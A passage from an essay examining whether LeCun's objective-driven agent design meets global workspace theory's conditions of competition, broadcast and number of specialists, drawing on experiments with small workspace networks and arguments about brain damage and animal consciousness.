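Here mⱼ is how well entry j matches the query, and γ is a small constant that leaves room for the answer "no good match". This is a kind of softmax function. Suppose a query about a bottle has matches of 3, 1 and 0 with the entries for the bottle, the kitchen and the dining room, and γ is 1. The shares are then about 81, 11 and 4 per cent. If one entry matches better, the others' shares fall, so the entries compete in a sense, but the kitchen still contributes to the answer.

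Doubling the match scores to 6, 2 and 0 raises the bottle's share to 98 per cent, which is close to a single winner. LeCun allows a threshold instead, which would shut out weak entries. Even then, the entries would compete only to match one module's query at one moment. Another module can query the memory about the kitchen at the same time and retrieve that entry, so the memory has no single winner for the whole agent. The memory also adds a new entry when nothing matches, so a new entry doesn't have to replace an old one.

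The policy networks are the strongest candidates for independent specialists, and they are also the most likely to conflict. If the lane-keeping policy calls for 20 per cent braking and the distance-keeping policy for 60 per cent, the car has to settle on one figure. It could use the average, the larger figure, or the figure from the more urgent policy. Only the last two would involve competition, and LeCun doesn't choose among the three. Competition for the brakes doesn't require a workspace anyway. Murray Shanahan's 2006 paper describes a simulated robot whose purely reactive circuit already uses a winner-takes-all rule to choose between actions, and by his account only the contents of the robot's separate workspace count as conscious.

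### Does the configurator replace the competition?

LeCun's configurator sets the weights, determines what perception looks for, and adapts the world model to the task. One could argue that this design doesn't need competition because the configurator assigns priorities in advance, or that the configurator is the top-down half of a competition.

In the warehouse example, the configurator's influence is easy to measure by raising the battery weight while holding the collision and curiosity weights fixed. Plan A overtakes plan B once the battery weight passes 0.6, so raising it from 0.5 to 0.65 sends the robot down the crowded corridor. Top-down influence should look like this, since a change in priority changes the outcome while the costs themselves stay the same.

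The bottom-up half also holds, within limits. Baars held that a sufficiently important signal breaks through even when attention is elsewhere. If the collision cost of plan B jumped from 2 to 100, it would add 30 to the total at its weight of 0.3, and the robot would drop the plan regardless of the battery drive. This works only if the configurator can't set the weight to zero. LeCun raises a related concern that elaborate adjustment of the intrinsic costs could make the basic drives hard to control, and he suggests leaving the flexible adjustment to the learned terms.

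Whether anything competes in perception is more doubtful. LeCun says that only a small part of what the agent perceives matters for any given task, and that the configurator primes perception to extract that part. A car primed for traffic ignores the leaves on the trees. LeCun doesn't specify whether a fire in one of those trees would get through. If it would, traffic and fire are competing on unequal terms, and if it wouldn't, the configurator works like the email rule.

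The clearest bottleneck in the design is the single world-model engine, which the agent can use for only one complex task at a time. Recharging, tidying a shelf and answering a question might all need it, and a task without it has to use a policy network or wait. This is the closest thing in the design to Baars's limited stage. But LeCun gives no common measure for ranking one task against another, and he leaves open how the configurator chooses even the subgoals within a task. The configurator could turn out to choose among competing bids from other modules, or it could simply work through a list of tasks. Only the first would fit the theory, and nobody has built either.

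LeCun also comes close to describing rivalry when he mentions the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see first from one side and then from the other. In his design, each reading could correspond to a different value of a latent variable, which represents what the agent can't tell from its input. He says the proposal has no mechanism for switching between readings. So the agent can represent two conflicting contents within one sense, the kind that compete in the experiments, but nothing makes them compete.

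The number of such contents could become very large. If the latent variable can take three values at each step, a single specialist would produce all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible futures in a ten-step prediction. LeCun says that the agent would have to search selectively and prune the rest. Pruning excludes candidates before the agent has worked them through, so it is closer to what the theory means by losing than the final choice of a plan is.

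### What would add a real competition

The smallest sufficient change would probably be a limit on what the planner can read. LeCun's memory already has an entry for each thing in the world. The other modules could write entries there too. For example, the cost module could add "battery low" and a policy network could add "brake now". Each entry would have a strength on a shared scale, and only the four strongest would be available to the world model, the actor and everything else in each planning cycle. The fifth would have no effect on the plan, even if it turned out to matter. The configurator could act as the top-down part of this competition by raising an entry's strength to suit the task.

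Items already in the workspace would also have to keep competing for their places, since otherwise whatever got in first could stay forever. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a refresh function to their own design to prevent this. It ranks the current contents alongside the newcomers and keeps the highest-scoring items. For example, if a workspace with three places holds items scoring 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the newcomers score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, it keeps the items scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two old items drop out.

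Competition would also let the agent vary the order in which its modules run. The planning cycle always goes from the actor to the world model to the cost module and back. Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues point out in *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* (2025) that when modules compete for a workspace, the winner of each round helps determine what happens next, so even two modules can run in any order the problem requires.

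A planner with real competition has existed for about twenty years, on a very small scale. In *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, Shanahan (2006) added a second circuit to the simulated robot whose reactive circuit settles on one action without a workspace. The second circuit predicts the results of actions, using almost 40,000 simulated neurons. Three areas store associations about what each action would lead to. They compete to put their next image into the workspace, which broadcasts the winner back to all three.

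In one run the robot sees a green cylinder. One motor area favors turning right and another favors turning left. Turning right has the higher salience, Shanahan's term for strength, but a veto blocks any action until that action's salience passes a threshold. The robot imagines turning right, and the image of a red cylinder, which it has learned to treat as bad, enters the workspace. The salience of turning right falls, and turning left takes over. The robot then imagines a blue cylinder, which it has learned to treat as good, and the salience of turning left rises enough to lift the veto. The robot turns left about 17 seconds after it first saw the green cylinder.

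So competition and planning by imagination can work together, with only three competing areas. But the robot's world contained only three cylinders, and a script supplied all the associations in advance. Competition also has a drawback for planning, because Shanahan's robot imagines one option at a time. He concedes that it ignores large parts of the space of possible plans, which traditional planning programs can typically search completely.

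An engineer who wants the best plan has little reason to exclude candidates before scoring them, unless scoring is slow. It often is; V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, needs 16 seconds to choose each action.

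## Does a workspace do any work when there are only a few specialists?

The best-known practical argument for a workspace depends on having many specialists. Nobody can say in advance which specialist will need which result, so ideally each one could send its results to every other. Connecting N specialists directly takes N(N − 1) one-way links. With a workspace, each specialist needs one link for writing and one for reading, for a total of 2N.

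| Specialists | Direct links | Links through a workspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 30 | 12 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 |

With two specialists, a workspace needs more links than connecting them directly, and with three it needs the same number. It saves 18 links in a system with six specialists, the number of boxes in LeCun's diagram, and 9,700 in a system with 100. Saving links is therefore a strong reason for a large brain to have a workspace, but a fairly weak one for a six-part machine.

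*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument about computation. If every specialist in a network compares itself with every other, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of specialists. If they instead write to and read from a few shared slots, it grows in proportion to the number of specialists. One of the paper's tests divides an image into 256 patches and treats each as a specialist. Direct comparison takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 steps, while a workspace with eight slots takes about 2 × 256 × 8 = 4,096. But the paper's default settings for a modular network are six specialists and four slots, where the same calculation gives 36 steps for direct comparison and 48 for the workspace. With four slots, the workspace takes fewer steps only when there are more than eight specialists.

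### What the link count leaves out

A workspace needs fewer links than direct connections partly because it carries less at a time. Suppose each of six specialists has a result that all the others need. Direct links deliver all 30 messages at once. A workspace that holds one result at a time needs six rounds, and with 100 specialists it needs 100 rounds. Systems with more specialists save more links but also have longer queues, so they benefit more from a good rule for deciding what goes in.

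Many designs also don't need every possible link. Leaving the configurator aside, LeCun's planning cycle uses three links to pass on the perceived state, three for the loop of plans, predictions and scores, and two to fill the memory. That is about eight of the 20 possible links among five modules. A workspace would need ten, so it would not save links in this design.

The count also overlooks that a link between specialists with different codes has to translate between them. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* proposes a single shared code that every specialist learns to translate into and out of. Learning a direct translation between two specialists usually takes matched examples, such as pictures with captions. Six specialists form 15 pairs, each needing its own kind of matched example, and 100 form 4,950. Some kinds hardly exist, and the paper gives the example of smells and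 video game states, which nobody has recorded together.

A workspace can be trained on round trips, in which translating from one code to another and back has to return the original. This can help even with two specialists. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a workspace trained this way to join a frozen vision network to a frozen language network needed fewer matched examples. But two direct translators could also learn from round trips, so with only two specialists the training method probably accounts for much of the benefit.

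Another benefit of a workspace grows with the number of steps in a task. Nakanishi and colleagues argue that a fixed pipeline would need a large tree of modules to match the free ordering that a workspace allows. Over five steps, two modules can run in 2⁵ = 32 orders, and a tree covering them all would contain 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 module copies. A workspace needs only the two modules and something to choose between them. The paper reports no experiment on this point, but the arithmetic favours a workspace even for a very small system, as long as its tasks are long and varied.

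Having the right links doesn't make something a workspace, either. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether part of a network takes in signals from the specialists, transforms them and sends varied results back. Kanai tested the measure on a simulated network with four specialist modules of 12 nodes each. The network also had one group of nodes that did all three things and three groups that didn't: nodes that mostly sent, nodes that mostly received, and a densely connected hub whose nodes all carried nearly the same signal. The measure picked out the group that did all three.

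A system with any number of specialists can get the top score on Kanai's measure, but the measure is poor at telling workspaces from other arrangements when there are few specialists. One component scores how evenly traffic spreads over the possible routes from one specialist to another. With m specialists there are m² routes, counting those that lead back to their source, and a candidate workspace that serves only one route scores 1/m². That is 0.0001 with 100 specialists, 0.06 with four and 0.25 with two. So on this component, a channel that only carries traffic from one module to another scores much closer to a workspace in a small system than in a large one.

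### Two input modules and a world model

*Multimodal Dreaming* (Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen, 2025) is a small experiment, and the closest to LeCun's design. It gives an agent a world model, an actor and a critic, with a workspace between them and the senses. The agent sees one coloured shape and has to move it to the centre of the screen and turn it upright. It receives the scene both as an image and as a list of attributes, such as position, angle and colour. A frozen network encodes each version in ten numbers, and the workspace merges the two into one list of ten. The world model predicts the next state of the workspace, and the actor and critic learn from the predicted sequences.

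The agent reached a fixed standard of performance after about 20,000 steps in the environment. Dreamer, which also learns from imagined sequences, needed about 200,000, as did a version of Dreamer that used the same frozen encoders without a workspace. This suggests that the encoders alone don't explain the gain. An agent with the workspace but no world model also took about 200,000 steps, and one with the encoders but neither a workspace nor a world model took 400,000. When the researchers removed the image or the attributes, only the agents with a workspace kept working.

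This workspace doesn't reduce the number of connections. It needs an encoder and a decoder for each of its two inputs, four networks in all, where two direct translators would do. Its benefit presumably comes from the shared code, which puts a picture of a red egg and a description of one in nearly the same place.

The workspace's benefit doesn't come from competition, since it gave both inputs a fixed weight of one half during training. When one input disappeared, the researchers reset the weights by hand. They also pretrained the workspace on randomly sampled observations, and the figure of 20,000 steps apparently leaves this out. The agent's final score was slightly below Dreamer's, and the researchers report these results for only one simple environment. The agent is good evidence that a shared code can help a world model when there are only two senses, but it provides little evidence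 about a workspace that has to choose between inputs.

### Choosing among two or three sources

The same group later added a way to choose among inputs. In *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) froze a workspace and trained a small selector to set how much each input contributes. The selector first mixes all the inputs equally, then compares each one with the mixture to set its weight. In one test, the inputs were a text, an image and a list of attributes for the same shape, and the researchers added noise to two of the three. In the other, the inputs were a film's poster and synopsis, one of them corrupted, and the task was to name the film's genres.

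The comparison systems were two established networks for combining inputs, both retrained end to end on the noisy data. The selector performed better than both at most noise levels it wasn't trained on. On the shapes, it had 4,544 trainable parameters, against 92,578 and 113,340 for the other two, but its count excludes the workspace, which was trained beforehand.

In a harder test, one of the three inputs was always noisy during training and was the only clean one during testing. The selector's accuracy fell by less than five per cent, while the workspace with random weights collapsed and the other two networks did much worse. The selector had apparently learned something general about how to recognize an unreliable source. That ability is useful to any robot with two sensors and doesn't require many specialists. The two tests differed in data, noise and task as well as in the number of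 inputs, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of adding a third input.

### Three modules that take turns

*Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) comes close to testing the argument about order. Its network adds two numbers and reports the last digit of the sum. One module reads a digit, one adds 1 to the number in the workspace, and one gives the answer. To add 3 to 2, a trained router should call the reading module, then the adding module three times to take the workspace from 2 to 5, and then the answering module.

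The router learned to do this perfectly when the digits came in a simple code, and a version that read handwritten digits was right 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then left some additions out of training and compared the simple-code version with two standard networks, an LSTM and a transformer. The workspace network had fewer parameters and did significantly better in all but one condition. It did better because it reused one operation as often as the task required, and the standard networks showed no sign of counting up in steps.

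The comparison somewhat favored the workspace network, because its adding module was built by hand. The other networks had to learn addition from examples, while this one only had to learn when to use the module. Still, the two link counts are equal when there are three specialists, so the saving in links can't explain the result.

### Four modules and a test of who does the thinking

All of these studies judged a workspace by how well the whole system performed. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) asked what the modules do with a broadcast. They trained a small language model with four modules. One reads records of who holds which object, and another reads records of where each person is. The other two have no records and only compete for the workspace. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to find the holder in the first set of records and that person's location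 in the second.

Four trained models correctly answered 98 per cent of the questions that needed more than one memory. Switching the workspace off lowered their accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one memory. This shows that the models depended on the workspace, but the first module might have worked out the whole answer and sent it across, so that the second only had to report it.

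To check, He and Wu swapped messages between stories. In one story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They took the message about who has the football from the Bill story and put it into the Jeff story. A module that ignored the message would output "room", and one that passed on a finished answer would output "kitchen". A module that took the name Bill from the message and looked up his location in its own memory would output "hospital". The models gave the last kind of answer in 97 per cent of 2,048 cases, against 0.4 per cent without the swap.

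The same design didn't always produce this behaviour. Two further models with identical modules differed only in their training data, and one of them learned to pass on finished answers. Two other models had four modules and a competitive broadcast, but a single module read all the records and the broadcast went almost unused. Cutting it off left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct. Whether the models relied on the broadcast depended on whether the knowledge was split between modules, so counting modules would miss the difference.

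Other results from He and Wu count against the idea that a workspace is indispensable at this size:

- When they allowed the answering module to read both memories, so that it could have managed alone, it still lost 75 points when the workspace went off. Training had made it depend on something it didn't need, so a large loss after removal is poor evidence of necessity.
- When they replaced the learned competition with equal weights of one fifth for each module and for an empty option, the models still used the messages in the same way. Four messages can apparently share a channel without drowning one another out. A hundred messages at one per cent each might be a different matter.
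- A version whose modules sent each other messages point to point also passed the tests. With only two modules that know anything, a direct line can do the job, as the link count suggests.

The workspace is more useful when several modules need the same message. In one variant, a module with information about who held each object sent messages to three others, which had information about people's locations, colours and access rights. Swapping one message made all three give the answers that matched the new message in 84 per cent of episodes, compared with 3 per cent without the swap. Each of the three used the same name to look up a different fact, which is roughly what Baars meant by broadcast.

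Broadcast can also do harm. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) compares agents that share a core, one of which has a four-slot workspace. Removing the workspace eliminated that agent's measured signs of information access, but broadcasting also amplified its internal noise. The slots feed the part that chooses actions, so even a workspace with very few readers can spread errors as well as useful results.

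### The older systems

Goyal and colleagues used more specialists than the recent studies and made the cleanest comparison, testing the same specialists with and without a workspace. Without it, every specialist attends directly to every other. They trained networks of ten specialists on one Atari game and then on another, for 36 pairs of games. With the workspace, the median score was 13 per cent higher on one game of the pair and 11 per cent higher on the other.

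In their test with four specialists, the networks had to generate images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. When the specialists communicated directly, a single specialist was active for every pixel. When they communicated through a workspace, one specialist worked on the digits and two others on different parts of the background. The workspace's limited capacity seems to have pushed the specialists into separate jobs. If that holds more widely, designers need not build specialists before connecting them, because a small workspace can help create them.

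Some of the other gains were small. On a test of tracking hidden objects in videos, the workspace raised accuracy from 70.8 to 71.3 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs.

Goyal and colleagues varied the size of the workspace in a task with bouncing balls. They scored how cleanly the network assigned different balls to different slots of its own, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Slots in the workspace | Score |
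|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.35 |

A workspace that was too small did worse than none, and one with ten slots did barely better than none. In a related test, the workspace's advantage over other networks grew when there were six to eight balls instead of four. Both results suggest that a workspace helps when its capacity suits the number of things the system has to track, though neither concerns the number of specialists. This fits the conclusion from rivalry experiments that contents matter more than specialists.

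The Perceiver, a network that squeezes a large input through a small bottleneck, is a doubtful case. Juliani and colleagues argued in 2022 that it functions as a global workspace. Goyal and colleagues had already noted that, unlike their own design, the Perceiver's bottleneck keeps reading from positions in the input and doesn't maintain separate specialists. It is hard to say how many specialists such a system has. Image patches are poor candidates because a patch has no job of its own, an objection that also applies to the 256 patches in Goyal and colleagues' triangle test. Counting patches easily gives very large numbers, but these have little bearing on the theory.

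Shanahan's robot had three competing areas. He did not compare it with another system, except to note that without its imagination the robot would have turned straight towards the bad cylinder. He also measured how closely the activity in each area matched the contents of the workspace. The three areas never all matched it at once, because an area falls silent when it has no stored pattern close to the broadcast. With only three areas, each one that falls silent is a third of the broadcast's receivers.

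Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux's 1998 simulation used the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The network could do routine tasks, such as reading a word or naming a patch of colour, through direct connections. Workspace activity increased when the network was learning an unfamiliar task, when the task took effort, and after mistakes. The simulation compared easy and hard tasks within one network, and the hard task needed only two sources that disagreed.

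### What this means for a system with few parts

The table sets the systems against the link count.

| System | Specialists | Direct links | Links through a workspace | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maytié and colleagues | 2 inputs | 2 | 4 | Which input was available |
| Bertin-Johannet and colleagues | 2 or 3 inputs | 2 or 6 | 4 or 6 | Noise, tasks, which input was clean |
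| Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen | 3 | 6 | 6 | Which additions were in training |
| Shanahan | 3 | 6 | 6 | Nothing |
| He and Wu | 4 | 12 | 8 | Who knew what, number of receivers, number of facts |
| Goyal and colleagues | 4, 6 or 10 | 12, 30 or 90 | 8, 12 or 20 | Slots, number of balls |

Most of the benefits appeared where the workspace saved few or no links between specialists. A workspace can therefore be useful with two, three or four specialists, because it provides a shared code, lets operations be reused in any order and allows a reliable source to be chosen. It is unclear whether adding specialists makes it more useful, because the researchers varied almost everything except the number of specialists. Goyal and colleagues used three different numbers, but on different tasks.

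LeCun's agent would get some of these benefits without a workspace. Its perception module, world model and cost module all use the same description of the state, so they already share a code. A selector would help if the agent had several senses and one of them failed. The clearest gain would probably be in tasks that need the modules in an unusual order, because the planning cycle always runs them in the same order. These engineering reasons for a workspace apply about as well to six modules as to sixty.

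None of this is evidence that any of these systems is conscious. A telephone exchange also reduces the number of links needed, and nobody takes that as a sign of experience. The agent with two inputs learned faster because its inputs shared a code, which explains the whole improvement without appealing to consciousness. Maytié and colleagues neither adopt nor reject the theory's assumptions about consciousness.

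Testing whether the broadcast is useful is better for ruling out a workspace than for confirming one. A system whose modules ignore the broadcast is built like a workspace but doesn't function as one. This is true of the models in which one module read everything, though they would pass a checklist that required only four modules, a competition and a broadcast. A system that does use its broadcast has met only one of the theory's conditions.

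## Does the theory quietly require a brain-like number of specialists?

A workspace can be useful with three or four specialists, but that doesn't settle whether so small a system would be conscious according to global workspace theory. Baars and Dehaene write of "many" specialists, and there are three ways to read this. Having many specialists could be part of the definition, so that a shared store with six readers isn't a global workspace. It could be a by-product, if any system with the problems that a workspace solves tends to have a lot of specialists. Or it could simply be a fact about human brains that the theory doesn't require.

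Having six modules could by itself rule out LeCun's agent only if the theory's definition requires a larger number of specialists. If the number is a by-product, six modules are enough as long as they face the right problems.

The experiments behind the theory don't show which of these readings is right. Studies of rivalry and the attentional blink vary whether a picture or a letter reaches the workspace, but not how many specialists the viewer has, since every viewer has a more or less complete human set. The arguments about number therefore come mostly from imagined systems, brain damage and animals.

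### What the job of a workspace needs

The by-product reading is the easiest to check. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list four things consciousness does on Baars's account (classification, coherence, coordination and correction), so we can ask how many specialists each one requires.

Classification means sorting important information from the rest. It requires more contents than the system can handle, but a single busy specialist could produce those. Coherence means keeping one consistent picture of the world. Conflicts can arise within vision, as when the impossible trident, a drawing whose prongs don't fit together as a solid object, looks different as the viewer traces it. Coordination means getting several processors to work on one problem, so it takes at least two.

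Correction means catching one's own mistakes. In a 1979 experiment by Ellen Langer and Lois Imber, two groups, called "Bosses" and "Assistants", did the same coding task, and the experimenters told the Assistants that they were bad at it. The groups performed equally well while the task was still conscious, but the Assistants did worse once it had become automatic. Baars argues that people who no longer have conscious access to their own performance can't check misleading feedback against it. Correction therefore again needs two specialists, one to do the task and one to monitor it.

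So none of the four problems requires more than two specialists. The saving in connections grows with the number of specialists, but we learn little from that about what a workspace is. LeCun's agent faces all four problems with its six modules. For example, its world model can correct itself by comparing each prediction with the next image.

This supports the by-product reading if, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume, consciousness has effects and requires only the features that explain its usefulness. Someone who thinks experience depends on something with no useful effect can accept everything about the four functions and still insist on a large number of specialists.

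### Workspaces made of a few neurons

The pressure towards a large number comes from very small systems. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, claimed that for each current model of consciousness one can describe a tiny network that has the feature the model relies on and that nobody would want to call conscious. These are their examples:

| Network | Neurons | Feature |
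|---|---|---|
| Two neurons that signal to each other | 2 | Recurrence, in which activity feeds back on itself |
| A thermostat's sensor and switch | 2 | A loop between perceiving and acting |
| Three connected neurons that fire together | 3 | Synchrony |
| Three competing neurons, three inputs and one controller | 7 | A winner-takes-all contest |
| Three loosely linked clusters of three | 9 | A high score on a measure of complexity |

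They also consider adding attention, as in models where a driver consciously sees a road sign only when planning the route requires it. But a second group of neurons can supply attention to a network as one extra input, and that group can be very small too.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise an objection to their own conditions by describing a workspace of five neurons. Two sensory neurons, which respond to different inputs, serve as perceptual modules. They feed a neuron that controls ignition, and another neuron does the workspace's processing. The processing neuron sends its result to a fifth neuron, which moves a robotic limb, and back to the two sensory neurons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that this system comes close to meeting their conditions and might meet them fully with a few more neurons. They also agree that a system that small could hardly be conscious.

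The network has three specialists, the two sensory neurons and the action neuron. The language agent that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think could be conscious also has three. So if the agent could be conscious and the network couldn't, the number of specialists doesn't explain the difference.

### Would a minimum number help?

Herzog and colleagues anticipate the reply that consciousness needs a certain number of neurons. They imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to the neighbours on its left and right. There is no obvious reason to think this line is more capable of consciousness than a line of three neurons.

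The same argument works against requiring a minimum number of specialists. If the theory required 100, one could add 97 sensory neurons, each responding to a different input, to the five-neuron workspace. The network would then have 100 specialists and 102 neurons. Each specialist has its own job, works while the others work, can lose the competition, and would keep working if others were gone. Picking one winner takes 99 pairwise comparisons, but even at ten neurons per comparison the whole network would have fewer than 1,100 neurons. Anyone who finds the five-neuron workspace absurd will presumably find this one absurd too. The theory also gives no reason to set the minimum at 100 rather than 99 or 101.

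A requirement on what each specialist can do works better than one on how many there are. In their commentary on Anthropic's study, Butlin and his co-authors took the full theory to require modules that do fairly sophisticated work on their own. Single neurons fail that requirement, however many there are. LeCun's perception module and world model would pass easily, since the video encoder in V-JEPA 2 alone has up to a billion parameters. The agent's simplest drives, which multiply a sensor reading by a weight, would fail. The requirement would therefore cut a modest robot's count from 31 specialists to about 19, and those left would be the ones that make the robot unlike a five-neuron network.

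It is harder to say how one would measure sophistication. The network of nine neurons shows the problem. Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998 to look for a cluster of neurons with weak links to the neurons around it and many possible states of its own. Herzog and colleagues let each of their nine neurons take 2ᵖ states, which p bits describe. The three neurons in a cluster agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in 50, on the third in 25, and so on. The total time is

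100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200 × (1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds

This stays below 200 however many bits there are, so there is no limit on how high nine neurons can score. The example is a little unfair, because with 20 bits each "neuron" has more than a million possible states, and most of the complexity has moved inside it. Still, it is a reason not to replace a minimum number with a minimum score.

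### A missing condition

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer the five-neuron case by allowing that consciousness may have some further necessary condition, which they call X. They point out that most functional theories have the same problem, because some simple system will usually satisfy any theory simple enough to be attractive. They require any proposed X to be plausible and well motivated by the science of consciousness, and to exclude the machines in question. Otherwise, they say, appealing to X is just a way to end the discussion.

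The candidates they consider are the capacities to represent, to think, to act as an agent, and to have a point of view. None of these is a number of specialists. They take the idea of a point of view from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who explains it partly as a creature's ability to tell changes it caused from those that happened anyway. A network of five neurons probably lacks most of these capacities.

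An agent built on LeCun's design can plausibly tell the effects of its own actions from those of other people's, because its world model takes the agent's actions into account. If the model predicts that braking will widen the gap to the car in front by two metres, and the gap widens by five, the agent can attribute the other three metres to the other driver. It needs only a perception module and a world model to do this, and a hundred more specialists would not make it any better at it.

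Another response is to accept that tiny networks are slightly conscious. Herzog and colleagues object that this does not explain why each person has a single consciousness. If two networks of three neurons are each slightly conscious, connecting them might produce one mind, leave two, or create several new ones. The same question would arise about each module in a six-module agent. Herzog and colleagues propose the small network argument as a benchmark that every model of consciousness should have to meet. *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) also discusses standards for such theories.

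### Taking specialists away

Thought experiments that start from a conscious person favour a low minimum number of specialists. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini change one feature at a time and ask whether the person would stop being conscious. If someone's working memory grew from about seven items to ten thousand, they think the person would be "superconscious", aware of vastly more. If someone acquired a new module that could send information to the workspace but receive nothing back, they doubt that this would end the person's consciousness. They also think that people who lost all visual experience would still be conscious if they kept their "feelings of knowing", Baars's name for the vaguer experience of grasping a concept or a judgement.

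The example of losing vision comes closest to the question about number, and it can be extended. A person with 300 specialists could lose the one for faces, then the one for motion, then the one for colour, and so on until only the workspace was left. Each loss would remove some possible contents of experience, but it doesn't seem obvious at any point that experience itself has ended. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say only that they have no strong intuition that a workspace without specialists would be conscious, which is weaker than a strong intuition that it wouldn't be.

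The lack of a cut-off for "many" doesn't show that six specialists are enough. Nobody can say exactly which lost hair makes a man bald, yet a man with three hairs is bald. But the lack of a cut-off is a problem for a definition that requires "many" specialists, because "many" is vague and consciousness may not be. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) includes determinacy among ten features that consciousness might necessarily have, meaning that at any moment there is either some experience, however dim, or none. If determinacy holds, a definition that says only "many" leaves some cases undecided that must have a definite answer. He doubts that anyone can currently show determinacy to be essential, so this is a difficulty for some versions of the definition but doesn't refute them all.

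There is a reason for the minimum of two specialists that VanRullen and Kanai set. With only one, the workspace could only send a content back to where it came from. There seems to be no comparable reason to require 17 or 100. LeCun's complete agent would easily meet the minimum of two. The robot-arm system V-JEPA 2-AC would be a borderline case, because it has one clear specialist and perhaps a second.

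### People who have lost specialists

Brain damage causes some of these removals. In prosopagnosia, for example, a person has trouble recognizing faces. A reader described more serious cases in a comment on *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, a Brains Blog post by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who defends a workspace theory. Damage to Wernicke's area may leave someone unable to understand language or communicate with it, and damage to the prefrontal cortex may stop someone from introspecting. Damage to the anterior cingulate can cause akinetic mutism, in which a patient is awake but barely moves or speaks. The reader observed that people tend to regard such patients as conscious if they show any ability to perceive their surroundings.

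Of these, only damage to Wernicke's area is a clear case of a missing specialist. The other injuries are in regions where Dehaene and Changeux place much of the workspace itself, so those patients may have a damaged workspace but most of their specialists. If they are conscious, that is a puzzle for the theory's account of the workspace and has little to do with how many specialists a mind needs. Damage to Wernicke's area is better evidence, and it suggests that a person can lose a major specialist, and everything that depends on it, without losing consciousness.

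Even so, no patient is left with anywhere near as few as six specialists. By the earlier estimate, the cortex has perhaps a few dozen to a few hundred, and someone whose injury spared only six would almost certainly be unable to report anything. Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, make the general point that everyday signs of consciousness, such as speech and deliberate control of behaviour, are hard to use with infants and people with brain damage, and may not be valid even when they can be used. Studying brain injuries therefore stops being informative well before the number of specialists falls as low as in LeCun's design.

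Carruthers's reply to the comment was more radical. He said that what people tend to think about such patients is irrelevant, because intuitions differ so much. Some people think that only humans are conscious, and others include plants or even subatomic particles. In his view there is no fact of the matter about phenomenal consciousness in infants, young children and some adults with brain damage. Anyone who shares his distrust of intuition also has less reason to accept the small network argument, which depends on the judgement that a few neurons plainly aren't conscious.

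### Animals with small brains

Carruthers's view comes from thinking about animals. He identifies phenomenal consciousness with globally broadcast nonconceptual content, the fine-grained kind a person has when seeing an exact shade of green, as opposed to judging that something is green. He argues that ignition makes broadcasting all or nothing in people. A human broadcast reaches, among others, systems for reporting, reflecting, and thinking about one's own thoughts. But some animals have the beginnings of some of these systems and lack others entirely, so their workspaces resemble a human one to varying degrees.

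For Carruthers, however, phenomenal consciousness doesn't come in degrees. Even being half awake definitely feels like something. So a degree of resemblance would have to settle a yes-or-no question. People learn the concept from their own experience, and nothing in that use of it fixes how much resemblance is enough. Any threshold would be a stipulation rather than a discovery. Carruthers doesn't think this matters, because on his theory there is no extra property for an animal to have or lack. In *The problem of animal consciousness*, Carruthers (2018) argues that if we knew completely how a chicken, a salmon or a honey bee works, calling it conscious would add only a label.

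In a follow-up post, The Brains Blog's *5. The Positive Semantic Argument*, Carruthers rejects another approach, asking whether a monkey has a state "like this", meaning one's own present experience. He thinks answering would require imagining a monkey that can reflect on its own states, and that monkey would be different from the real one.

If he is right, the theory doesn't require any particular number of specialists, even implicitly. The slides also make the point that minds probably resemble each other along several dimensions, and the number of specialists would be only one of them. LeCun's robot might be more like a person than a bee is in how far ahead it plans, but less like a person in the variety of its senses and in whether it has a workspace at all. Adding specialists would make the robot more like a person in one respect without bringing it to any boundary. The view has a consequence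 that is hard to accept, though. Every adult was once an infant, so it implies that everyone has passed from a condition in which there was no fact about whether they were conscious to one in which there was.

In *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, Birch (2020) finds two faults in Carruthers's argument. Carruthers treats the idea that consciousness has no degrees as beyond challenge, but is willing to give up the equally intuitive idea that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. Birch sees no reason to protect one and drop the other. He also thinks Carruthers is too quick to dismiss the possibility that consciousness goes with a core broadcast mechanism, which a wide range of animals would either have or lack.

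If animals with very different brains share a core workspace mechanism, that mechanism could hardly require as many specialists as the human brain has. One objection to Birch's proposal is that nobody can say which features of the workspace belong to the core without already knowing which animals are conscious. But if there is such a core, the objective-driven design is more likely to fail because it lacks competition and broadcast than because it has too few specialists.

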